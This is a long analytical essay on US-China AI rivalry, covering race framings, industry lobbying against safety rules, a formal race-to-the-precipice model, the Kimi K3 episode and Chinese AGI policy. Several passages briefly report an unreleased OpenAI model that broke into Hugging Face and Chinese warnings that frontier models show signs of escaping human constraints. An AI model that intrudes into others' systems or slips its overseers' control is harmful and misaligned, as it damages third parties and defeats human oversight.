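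Evidence on the Chinese military's ties to AI companies is mixed. *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes the companies that build China's best models as civilian, with little or no connection to the military. CSET examined nearly 3,000 Chinese military tenders for AI and found universities and newer, smaller firms among the suppliers. These findings are compatible, because the military may buy most of its AI from companies other than the leaders. A Chinese analyst could apply Kot's test to the United States, where the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI in the summer of 2025. Beijing would find an American data centre built to serve customers at least as suspicious as Washington finds a Chinese one.

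### Dependence as a weapon

Sacks's test of victory, an American market share of 80%, would leave most of the world reliant on one country's suppliers. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained why this might alarm a rival in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Global networks of finance and information tend to grow around a few hubs, because new users prefer to join where others already are. A government with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it or shut others out, which they call the panopticon and chokepoint effects. Washington has done both with the messaging system that banks use for international payments.

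Sacks hoped the same pull towards a dominant supplier would make the American stack a standard. Babic and Wong, who want the two countries to cooperate, list "leverage afforded through global dependence" among the benefits to America of selling chips. But Beijing is subject to that leverage, which Lutnick described more crudely when he talked of addiction.

Dependence on foreign chips differs somewhat from Japan's dependence on foreign oil before 1941, because chips keep working after an embargo, while oil must be replaced as it is burned. The danger in a chip embargo is that the other side's computing power keeps growing. Suppose China had 100 units of computing power, 80 of them on American chips that last five years. If Washington stopped selling, China would lose 16 units a year and have 68 left after two years. If the United States also started with 100 units and doubled its total each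 year, it would by then have 400, almost six times as much as China. It is uncertain how much such a gap would matter in a war, but it would open fast enough to worry a government that thought computing power was decisive.

Other parts of the stack can stop working suddenly. OpenAI, for example, cut off users in China in 2024. The AI Action Plan proposed features for checking a chip's location, which could make Chinese buyers fear a remote shutdown whether or not anyone built that capability. The Chinese regulator raised this question about the H20.

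Leverage on both sides can restrain both, and in October 2025 it apparently did. Neither country could keep its factories supplied without the other, so the two governments suspended their new export controls within weeks. A country that threatens its customers also loses them, which gives it a commercial reason not to restrict exports.

That restraint may not last, because both countries are trying to depend less on each other. The Pentagon bought a stake in America's main rare-earth mining company in July 2025, and China is paying to build up Huawei. As each country finds other suppliers, its rival loses leverage. A government that expects to lose leverage has some reason to use it early, and one that no longer depends on its rival has less to lose from a quarrel. Copeland's theory of trade expectations similarly holds that dependent states are more likely to start conflicts when they expect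 trade to worsen. By late 2026 Chinese buyers had seen Washington ban a chip, allow its sale for a fee, approve a better one and then cut off access to rented computing power, so they had little reason to count on next year's supply.

### From commercial strength to military strength

Powell's work on relative gains implies that a rival's commercial success is alarming only if it can become military force. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has studied how that happens with technologies that spread through the whole economy. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries rose more by adopting such technologies widely than by inventing them first. Germany led the world in chemicals before 1914, but the United States gained more from machine tools because it trained many ordinary engineers who could use them in many industries.

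Ding and Allan Dafoe applied the idea to war in *Engines of Power* (2023), using electricity as their main example. Electricity changed armed forces profoundly, but the change took decades, and much of it came indirectly, through more productive industry. Ding and Dafoe expect AI to follow a similar course.

Ding's account undercuts the claim that a contest for customers has no bearing on security, but it also gives the best reason to think such a contest is still fairly safe. In Fearon's and Powell's models, war occurs when power shifts quickly. On Ding's account, power shifts slowly, in ways the other side can see and copy.

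Ding's argument also implies that foreign market share is an odd measure of national power. If strength comes from using a technology throughout the economy, much of the benefit of an exported chip goes to the country that installs it. Nvidia profits when a Chinese factory buys its hardware, but the factory's higher productivity adds to China's power. Toner sees some value for the seller in Hollywood-style influence, but notes that foreign customers mostly want help with practical uses, which don't require hundreds of thousands of advanced chips.

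In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), Colin Kahl, a former under secretary of defense, argues that the two countries are in several contests at once: over the most advanced models, computing infrastructure, influence over which technologies and standards the world uses, and the integration of AI into robots, factories, vehicles and weapons. When he wrote, American companies controlled about 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10%. He fears that sales of H200 chips to China will help Chinese firms spread cheaper models abroad and put AI into machines, while American firms keep their lead in advanced services. He argues that the most likely result is an "asymmetric" balance with no clear winner.

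Kahl's picture of several contests is more reassuring than a single race, because a country that is behind in one and ahead in another has less cause for desperation. But some of these contests matter more directly to military power than others. China's manufacturing strength gives it an advantage in robots and vehicles, and a delivery-drone factory can switch to making armed drones much faster than a chatbot company can equip an army. If Chinese firms pull ahead in robots and vehicles, American officials may be the ones who see commercial success as a threat.

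Ding's argument is weakest on timing. His examples involve power stations, machine tools and generations of engineers, but an armed force can install new AI software in an afternoon. Learning to use it in combat takes much longer, because officers must retrain, suppliers must rewrite contracts and commanders must learn when to trust it. If AI systems take over much of that work, adoption could take years instead of the decades on which Ding's reassurance depends.

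## 2025 to 2026: commercial rivalry, lobbying and safety rules

If the United States and China treat AI as a contest for customers, they have less reason to fight over it, but the AI itself is no safer. Companies competing for customers have their own reasons to skip tests and release products early. Opponents of safety rules have used both framings, market share and decisive advantage, to argue that such rules would help China win.

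### A model of teams in a hurry

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is large, capability affects who wins much more than skipping precautions does.

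The model also includes "enmity", or e, which measures how bad each team thinks a rival's victory would be. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0, so it doesn't mind who wins if e is 0 and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose n teams are competing and none knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s − s(1 − e) = se more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains εse/μ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster if it wins, so it also loses ε/n. The gain equals the loss when s = μ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

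With μ at 0.5, the formula gives these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% |

Two teams with an enmity of 1, meaning they hate the thought of losing to each other, run a 75% risk of disaster. Halving their enmity cuts the risk to 50%, and halving it again removes the risk. But five teams with an enmity of 0.5 are in more danger than two teams with an enmity of 1.

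The risk also rises if the teams can see how they compare, because the leader then takes only as many precautions as its margin over the runner-up allows. With two teams, the chance of disaster rises from 75% to 83% at an enmity of 1, and from 50% to 67% at 0.5. AI companies are closer to this case, since they watch each other's scores on public leaderboards. In this model, the published tests that Kreps hoped would calm governments would lead companies to take fewer precautions.

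### Companies as the teams

Enmity is near 1 for a government that fears subordination and much lower for one that fears only lost sales. A government that fears subordination may even prefer a disaster to its rival's victory, a case that Armstrong and colleagues leave out. If the two governments were the only teams, the market-share framing would reduce the risks of both careless development and war.

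Companies build the leading models, and OpenAI would want to beat Anthropic however the US government described its rivalry with China. Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, says the actual race to AGI is mostly between US-based companies. Ferguson (2026), a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, describes two barely controlled races, one among a few companies and one between two superpowers, and thinks only money and physical limits constrain either.

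The market-share framing treats countries as if they were competing companies. The Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) calls this tempting but misleading, for a reason similar to Krugman's. Companies compete for shares of one market, but countries can all grow richer. A government that measures its success by its companies' sales also has a reason to want their products released sooner.

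In Armstrong and colleagues' model, five companies would need an enmity of 0.4 or less to be as safe as two teams with an enmity of 1. This may be an argument for the decisive-advantage framing, because a government that believed in it might merge its companies into a single project, as supporters of an American Manhattan Project wanted. Armstrong and colleagues also suggest merging teams to improve safety. However, the merged project would face a foreign rival that it feared much more than the companies had feared each other.

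The model fits a race for decisive advantage better than it fits a market, because the race in the model ends once and has one winner. In a market, a company that falls behind can regain the lead within months, so it has less to gain from a single reckless release. Customers and courts may also punish it for a faulty product. But every team in the model counts a disaster as the worst possible outcome. A real company might weigh only its own losses, which could be far smaller than the public's, and so take more risks than the model predicts.

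### The race as an argument against rules

*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, examines how American technology companies have used the race with China. One co-author set out much of the research in Transformer, drawing on newspaper advertisements, congressional testimony, company submissions to government, records of funding and careers, and interviews with China specialists. This evidence is good for establishing what companies said and asked for, but weaker for establishing what officials would have done if nobody had mentioned China.

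Technology executives were invoking competition with China before the present AI boom. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official concluded that this was just a sales pitch. The next year, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. He was testifying after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained millions of Facebook users' data. The AI Now Institute, which studies the industry's power, found the same argument in disputes over competition law and data privacy.

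In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have made companies test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill. In 2025 OpenAI sent the White House advice on its AI Action Plan. The document mentioned China more than 30 times and cited China as a reason for every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. That August, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund, Leading the Future, which raised over $100 million to support candidates favourable to the industry.

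Some of these appeals rely on fear of subordination. Marc Andreessen wrote that the greatest risk of AI was that China would win "global dominance". Arbel and Tokson quote Vice President JD Vance's worry that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." They also quote defence secretary Pete Hegseth's order that the armed forces accept the risks of "imperfect alignment" (AI systems not fully doing what their makers intend) because he considered moving too slowly riskier.

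Other framings of the rivalry are commercial. The American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta, ran advertisements about protecting America's "competitive edge" and opposed what it called a patchwork of state laws. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, David Sacks said it showed that Trump was right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI, which had "hamstrung American AI companies".

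The two framings affect safety policy somewhat differently. People who expect superintelligence have a reason to race, but also a reason to want oversight, because the technology could escape its makers' control. Biden's officials, some of whom took AGI seriously, restricted chip exports to China but also required American developers to report their largest training runs. If AI is seen as an ordinary product, there is less reason to rush but also little point in testing for catastrophe. Trump's officials dropped the reporting requirement and mostly stopped talking about AGI. Two administrations are too few to prove a connection, especially as Republicans often favour lighter regulation anyway.

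### Who gains from each framing

Chip sellers gain most from the market-share framing. Nvidia called export controls "misguided" and said that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world", which would also increase Nvidia's sales. Nvidia benefits less from the decisive-advantage framing, in which each chip in China brings a rival closer to AGI.

Companies that develop models have more mixed interests. They want foreign customers, but chip controls also slow their Chinese competitors. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies must stay ahead because AI will soon be able "to alter the balance of power among nations". Policymakers who accept this have a reason to restrict Chinese laboratories, which would leave Anthropic with fewer competitors. But the company also asks for binding rules on its own products, which simple self-interest explains less well.

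Defence contractors benefit commercially from fear of a military gap. The day after Trump's second inauguration, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post telling the president that America "Must Win the AI War". Wang had earlier told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and Scale won a deal worth $249 million in 2022. The software company Palantir, whose chief executive has argued that either America or its adversaries will "own AI", won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

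People who worry that AI could cause a catastrophe also contributed a good deal to the decisive-advantage framing. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that tries to reduce global catastrophic risks, funded RAND, CSET and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. It also gave $30 million to OpenAI and has close links with Anthropic. To persuade officials that AI could be catastrophic, the foundation's grantees first had to persuade them that AI would be extremely powerful, and some officials concluded that the United States should get it first. Transformer disclosed that the foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is its own main funder.

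Investors also have a financial interest in the debate. Aschenbrenner started a fund after publishing *Situational Awareness*, and it now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion, mostly in energy, chip and data-centre companies that would profit if the essay is right. Sacks has invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI.

Having an interest in an argument doesn't show that the argument is wrong. If selling chips abroad makes America safer, it does so whether or not Nvidia profits, and people often invest in what they already believe. Interests better explain why some arguments are repeated so often. They don't predict opinions very reliably, since several of the strongest warnings against a sprint to AGI came from RAND.

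### Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* reported that the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). It also cost roughly 40% less. Moonshot planned to publish the weights on 27 July for anyone to download.

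Sacks, by then co-chair of Trump's council of science advisers, responded the next day: "This is how you lose the AI race." He complained that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on new data centres and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release. He had made the same case in June, before the model existed, when he warned that the United States could lose a lead of six to nine months through too much regulation, as Moriarty reported in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (2026).

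About five weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed something close to what Sacks feared. It wanted the government to have standing authority to block advanced models that failed independent safety tests, with penalties tied to a company's worldwide revenue. Sacks told Axios that the danger was bureaucratic controls driven by "hysteria, fear, and companies seeking regulatory capture". He meant that a big company can welcome rules because smaller competitors can't afford to follow them.

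Others drew different lessons from the same results. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows*, reported that the investor Vinod Khosla blamed immigration policy and that Gary Marcus questioned America's trillion dollars of spending on AI. Sacks's explanation doesn't explain the results well, because a push for approval can't have slowed American models much before an approval system was in place. It makes more sense as a forecast of what such a system would do.

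About a week later, according to InternetUA's *Паніка через Kimi має припинитися* (2026), Sacks said the panic over Kimi had to stop. He now argued that American models were still ahead, and further ahead if unreleased models were included. He thought people had exaggerated Kimi's price advantage, since the model used more tokens and needed expensive hardware. He saw the fast-growing revenues of OpenAI and Anthropic as the best sign of who led the world market, and he credited Trump's light regulation.

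Sacks proposed light regulation when China seemed to be catching up, and credited it for America's lead when that lead seemed safe. Both claims could be true. But if a shrinking lead and a safe one both support the same policy, the state of the race adds very little to the argument for it.

His new confidence rested partly on government testing. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute had jointly tested Kimi K3's hacking skills. In one test, leading American models ran code of their choosing on the target in an average of 20 out of 41 scenarios, while Kimi K3 never did. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps and the best American models completed 28.5. These tests are good measures of one dangerous ability but weak evidence of who will win customers.

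The value of American safety rules depends partly on what freely available Chinese models can do. Axios pointed out that American regulators can't stop a Chinese company from publishing its models' weights. If a free Chinese model could do everything a blocked American one could, blocking the American one would protect hardly anyone. In July 2026 the American models were still much better at breaking into computers, so rules for them would have covered abilities that nobody could get by downloading Kimi K3. This justification for the rules weakens as Chinese models improve, unless Beijing adopts similar rules.

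The episode also led to calls for restrictions on Chinese models. TechCrunch's *Making sense of the panic over Chinese AI* (2026) mentions reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had lobbied regulators about open models from China. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of breaking American export controls by using Nvidia chips. *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026) warned that a ban would leave American researchers without tools that everyone else could use, and could undo progress in safety talks with Beijing. Competition for customers can therefore damage cooperation on safety even if it never comes close to causing a war.

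### What safety rules cost

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the race the "Regulation Sacrifice". In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, he argues that this belief depends on three assumptions: that a short period of fast, unregulated development produces a lasting lead, that rules slow companies down a lot, and that getting ahead without safeguards makes a country more secure. A measure reflecting this belief came close to becoming law in May 2025, when the House of Representatives voted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Supporters said that America would otherwise lose the AI race to China. The Senate later removed the measure.

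In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander tried to quantify the second assumption. He looked at the main safety bills of the time, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. They focused on making the biggest companies publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, check whether their models could help with biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure, and tell the government if so. Alexander estimated that the testing might cost OpenAI $25 million, or 0.1% of a $25 billion training run. People at AI laboratories told him that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the total nearer to 1%. He allowed another 1% for the rules campaigners were likely to ask for next.

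Alexander estimated that America had a tenfold advantage in computing power, which a 2% cost would reduce to about 9.8 times. He thought a tenfold advantage was worth one to two years of progress. At that rate, the cost would set American developers back by three to six days.

Chip sales matter far more by this estimate. Alexander cites projections from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that America would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued. Selling China an advanced chip then under discussion would cut the ratio to about 2. Writing before Trump approved sales of the H200, Alexander found it odd that people who warned that safety rules would lose the race often supported such sales. The two positions are consistent if the goal is market share, as it was for Sacks, rather than superintelligence,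 because selling chips in China increases market share and safety tests only add expense.

Alexander's estimate works best for rules about disclosure and testing. A rule that lets the government hold back a release delays companies as well as costing them money. A two-month review would use up between a fifth and a third of the lead Sacks described if all work stopped during it, but a company can go on using the model internally and training the next one. That reduces the lead lost, but also the protection the rule provides. The OpenAI model that attacked Hugging Face that July was still unreleased, so a check just before release would have come too late.

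Alexander makes an exception for rules that apply to everyone who uses AI. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 requires schools, hospitals and businesses that rely on AI for decisions to assess every year whether it discriminates, and to let the people affected appeal. A huge AI company could easily do this work, but a small business might give up on AI instead. Since China hopes to win by using AI throughout its economy, he thinks rules like these could harm America's position more than any safety bill.

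Safety rules might even help the United States compete. SB 53 makes developers report how they protect unreleased weights, which could make theft by Chinese spies harder. Alexander also expects that a small accident would lead to much stricter regulation than anything now proposed, so preventing one could save the industry time. Abiri goes further and says that good rules often speed up innovation by reducing uncertainty. Much of the research behind this claim concerns environmental law, where studies have generally found small effects on competitiveness. These findings give reason to doubt that safety rules would ruin the industry, but they don't prove that rules would make AI companies move faster.

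On the third assumption, Abiri argues that deregulation makes a country less secure. It first makes cyberattacks and disinformation easier, then lets small groups get help with biological weapons, and eventually leads companies to deploy AGI that they can't control. An American company could cause any of these harms to Americans, no matter how far behind China was.

### Whether first place lasts

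The remaining assumption is that a lead will last. Abiri notes that the gap in performance between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. If leads shrink that quickly, a permanent cut in safety brings only a temporary advantage. But the figures also fit Aschenbrenner's worry that a narrow lead leaves no time for safety work.

Arbel and Tokson, writing on the legal website Lawfare, think it brings little commercial advantage because AI products have few network effects. A product has network effects if it becomes more useful as more people use it, as a social network does when a user's friends join. One person's chatbot works just as well if everyone else uses another, and many customers choose whichever model is cheap and good enough. Chips are a partial exception because of the software that developers have built around them.

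Competitors also learn from the leader. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model to work through problems at length before answering, and kept its methods secret. But the release showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Arbel and Tokson concede that leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines have lasted for decades, because those technologies depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down. They also acknowledge strong arguments on both sides about whether AI companies will find a lasting advantage.

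The most important exception is AI that improves itself. Arbel and Tokson expect rivals to catch up because of diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity, but they acknowledge that exponential growth could produce a durable lead. Anyone who expects an intelligence explosion will therefore find their argument about chatbots irrelevant. The argument is a better response to Sacks, who did not expect an intelligence explosion but still warned that a few months of regulation could lose the race.

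Weak network effects make a lost lead less serious for a country, but they don't necessarily make companies more patient. Arbel and Tokson think that without talk of a race, laboratories would spend more time on testing, if only to avoid lawsuits. Yet customers who can switch easily can leave within days of a rival's better release. A company that spends three months on tests may win them back later, but until then it has to pay for its data centres without their revenue.

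## 2017 to 2026: how China describes the competition

An American framing can calm Chinese leaders only if they hear it and believe it. They have their own account of the competition, which doesn't match either of Washington's two accounts. Their plans treat AI mainly as a way to make the economy more productive and less dependent on foreigners. They want China to lead in AI, but they have rarely written about a single capability that would decide the competition.

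### The plans

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation AI Development Plan. The plan called for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also set a target for the industry's size at each stage, ending with 1 trillion yuan (then about $150 billion) for AI itself and 10 trillion for related businesses. As *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) noted, the plan also promised a "safer, more comfortable and convenient society".

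A sales target is closer to David Sacks's 80% test than to the world domination Bostrom describes. But readers in Washington who found the plan threatening had some grounds, because the cabinet also called AI a new focus of international competition and made closer ties between civilian and military AI research one of the plan's main tasks.

By 2025 the cabinet cared more about getting people to use AI. In August it issued guidelines for an initiative called "AI+", which aims to put AI into science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. It wanted take-up of AI agents and AI-enabled devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings think tank in Washington, points out in the newsletter High Capacity that the initiative does not directly mention AGI.

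In July 2025, China also published a plan for governing AI worldwide, which Premier Li Qiang announced in Shanghai three days after Trump released the American AI Action Plan. That was almost certainly too little time to write it as a reply, but the contrast suited Chinese officials. Trump had promised American dominance, while Li called for "global solidarity" and common technical standards, as The Wire China reported.

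The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature adopted in March 2026, guides policy until 2030. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, writing in DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the previous one. In Euclera's English translation, the government promises to "seize strategic advantages in AI industrial applications", build hardware and software that China controls, and cut the cost of computing power for small firms. A sentence encouraging robots, agents and other technologies ends with "actively exploring pathways towards general AI".

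### A term with two translations

Those few words caused much argument, partly because the Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can mean either AGI or AI with many uses. Commenters on *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the term had been in Chinese AI plans since 2017. One of them preferred the translation "general-purpose artificial intelligence".

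Johanna Costigan, writing for DigiChina, also prefers "general-purpose". In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab accepts the looser meaning for 2017 but argues that the term must now mean something else, because the new plan lists general-purpose large models separately. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. The cabinet used the same words once in 2017, in a passage on mathematical theory, so Trivium's claim can be true only if they meant something different then.

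Qian has the better textual argument, but the verb matters at least as much as the noun. The government will only "explore" paths to general AI, while elsewhere in the same chapter it will "accelerate" breakthroughs and "build" datasets. The government's work report for 2026, which sets priorities for a single year, did not mention general AI.

### The case that China is not racing to AGI

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win. In a passage in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, he adds that people in the West are almost alone in promoting the stronger versions of the race story. He and Kristy Loke gave their evidence in The Wire China that September. Most influential policy advisers in China doubted that AGI was close, and thought that today's methods were a promising step towards it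 but probably not enough. The government was spending on spreading AI through the economy, which it hoped would end China's reliance on cheap exports. The two found no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project.

In April 2025, ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presented a dialogue between a sceptic and someone who believed China was racing to AGI. The LessWrong post *Comprehensive up to date resources* reproduces its conclusion that the sceptic had the stronger case, above all on government policy. Chinese officials mostly talked about using AI for things like industrial automation, and leading Chinese laboratories had far less money than their American competitors.

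Some industry leaders speak the same way. Qian cites Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, who contrasts China's practical use of AI with an American pursuit of AGI that he considers philosophical. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing for DigiChina, sees much of the five-year plan as an effort to waste fewer chips. About 28% of Chinese organisations' computing runs on shared cloud services, compared with 60% in the United States. As a result, many expensive processors sit in small data centres that use them inefficiently.

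This evidence shows what Beijing funds more clearly than what it wants. A government that thought AGI was a fantasy would write plans about factories and hospitals, but so might one that badly wanted AGI and couldn't buy enough chips to compete for it. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says Chinese developers have chosen to compete on other kinds of progress because of both constraints on the industry and Beijing's priorities. If the constraints matter more, a large increase in China's chip supply could change Beijing's goals.

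### The case that it wants AGI too

An article from the Jamestown Foundation (October 2025), an American research group, argued that people who think the Party is indifferent to AGI misunderstand how the Party works. The state builds computing centres, pays for research and sets standards, and expects companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance to turn breakthroughs into products. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, called AGI a certainty and artificial superintelligence "the ultimate goal". Alibaba sells cloud services, so Wu had a commercial reason to say this. But Sam Altman's predictions also help to sell OpenAI's products, and few Americans dismiss them for that reason.

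Other Chinese companies have the same ambition. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has long said that he wants to build AGI. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the developer Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist had called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". The post describes Chinese companies as convinced about AGI but not about superintelligence, on which the decisive-advantage framing mostly depends.

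Officials have also shown some interest in AGI. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, a professor who defines AGI as a machine that can act in and adapt to the physical and social world, briefed the Politburo at a session chaired by Xi Jinping. In the five-year plan, the government promises to study whether to build "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. Applications such as hospital chatbots would hardly need clusters of that size. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reported that the plan includes "extraordinary measures" to lead in AI and other advanced fields, and that researchers noticed more confidence in it than in the previous plan. Meicen Sun, one of those researchers, recalled that five years earlier Chinese science officials mainly wanted to avoid falling too far behind.

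Qian's description of Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled" fits this evidence best. She also explains why the two countries may be talking about different things. Many American researchers expect an intelligence explosion that happens in software alone. Chinese scientists more often expect intelligence to come from a loop that includes the physical world:

1. A model learns from images and sound as well as text.
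2. It predicts how its surroundings will respond to an action.
3. A robot carries out the action.
4. The result becomes new training data, and the model improves.

*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) found that China's leading state-funded AI institutes were exploring this kind of alternative. Such an alternative suits a country with many factories and too few chips, which Qian suspects is part of its appeal.

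The theory also affects how dangerous a race looks from Beijing. A robot can't practise a task a million times in an afternoon, so a feedback loop that runs through the physical world is slow. Someone who holds this view would expect power to shift gradually, which in Fearon's model gives a declining state little reason to attack. They would also see an American data centre full of coding agents as impressive but not decisive. If the American theory turned out to be right, their calm would be mistaken and might end suddenly.

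Chinese laboratories are doing much of what the American theory recommends, without describing it that way. In February 2026 the company MiniMax said that AI was generating 80% of its new code. The state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute reported a system that had found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Neither mentioned recursive self-improvement. Qian doesn't think they were hiding anything, since automating research is useful whatever one believes about AGI. She argues that counting references to AGI in Chinese speeches is a poor way to measure Chinese progress.

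### The armed forces

China treats AI as an economic technology, but it has always pursued military uses too. In a 2019 white paper, the government wrote that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". According to the defence publisher Janes, the new five-year plan prioritises the People's Liberation Army's move to "intelligentised" warfare, with an emphasis on AI and on unmanned and autonomous systems.

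The plan also shows how hard it is to separate the two uses. Its goals for commercial space companies include reusable rockets and better satellite production, along with a promise to strengthen "active space defense and swarm intelligent control". Chinese officials have used the phrase "civil-military integration" less in public since about 2020, but this list is an example of the practice. An American planner could apply Kot's test and conclude that China's institutions make civilian assurances hard to believe.

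Drone swarms and faster targeting threaten ships and launchers even if nobody builds AGI, so China could weaken crisis stability without any interest in a race for decisive advantage.

### An intelligence explosion in a Party journal

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay that went much further than any of the plans. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), 青原 (Qing Yuan, 2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in an outlet this authoritative.

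Similar warnings had come earlier. In February, according to China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences urged caution about superintelligence in an interview with a People's Daily commentator, headlined "Better slow than sorry". In July Xi told the Shanghai AI conference that AI must always remain "under human control", a passage translated in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. A week later *Qiushi*'s website published an article by 钟言 (Zhong Yan, 2026), *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), on the OpenAI model that had broken into Hugging Face. Zhong Yan explained the danger of a machine with a single goal but, unlike Qing Yuan, also included a sceptic, the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who considers such fears overblown.

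How much the essay reveals about policy is uncertain. Some readers think it expresses the journal's opinion rather than a decision by the leadership. Some Chinese readers also take 智能爆发, the phrase for "intelligence explosion", in the looser sense of a burst of progress. The editors stood by the passage and republished it on their website, 求是网, on 27 November as *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), without the complaints about other countries that appear later in the essay.

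Qing Yuan accepts that AI might improve itself very quickly, which is the premise that makes the decisive-advantage framing plausible. But the essay doesn't mention a winner. It describes a danger to humanity and proposes joint governance, starting with uncontroversial subjects such as weather warnings and disaster relief. It doesn't call for anyone to slow down.

That combination could help or hurt stability. A government that fears losing control has a reason to cooperate with its rival, as Katzke and Futerman hoped. But disbelief in an intelligence explosion helped keep Chinese leaders from seeing American laboratories as a mortal threat. If they come to share Qing Yuan's view, they could also conclude that an American company might set off the explosion and keep control of it.

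### How Chinese readers hear American words

American officials continued to talk about war while the White House was measuring the competition by market share. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?* plays clips of Doug Burgum, the interior secretary, saying that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race", and of Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, talking about keeping an American lead. A listener in Beijing has no obvious reason to think that Sacks and Krishnan speak for the government and Burgum does not.

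The best-known Chinese reaction to the Action Plan's opening line on dominance is still a complaint, which Transformer heard about in Shanghai, that the line made things difficult for advocates of safety rules. The speaker was worried about a debate inside China. If that worry is typical, American talk of dominance may first affect that debate, by weakening the people who want the Chinese government to be careful.

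Chorzempa compares the dominance line with the martial language of China's five-year plan, in which officials want to "storm heavily fortified positions" and win the "strategic initiative". The comparison is fair, but translation exaggerates the martial tone. The Chinese phrase for storming fortifications is commonly used for any hard task, and the Party used it for years in its campaign against rural poverty. Trump's officials use "dominance" just as freely, including when they talk about natural gas. Each government probably takes the other's clichés literally, even though it recognises its own.

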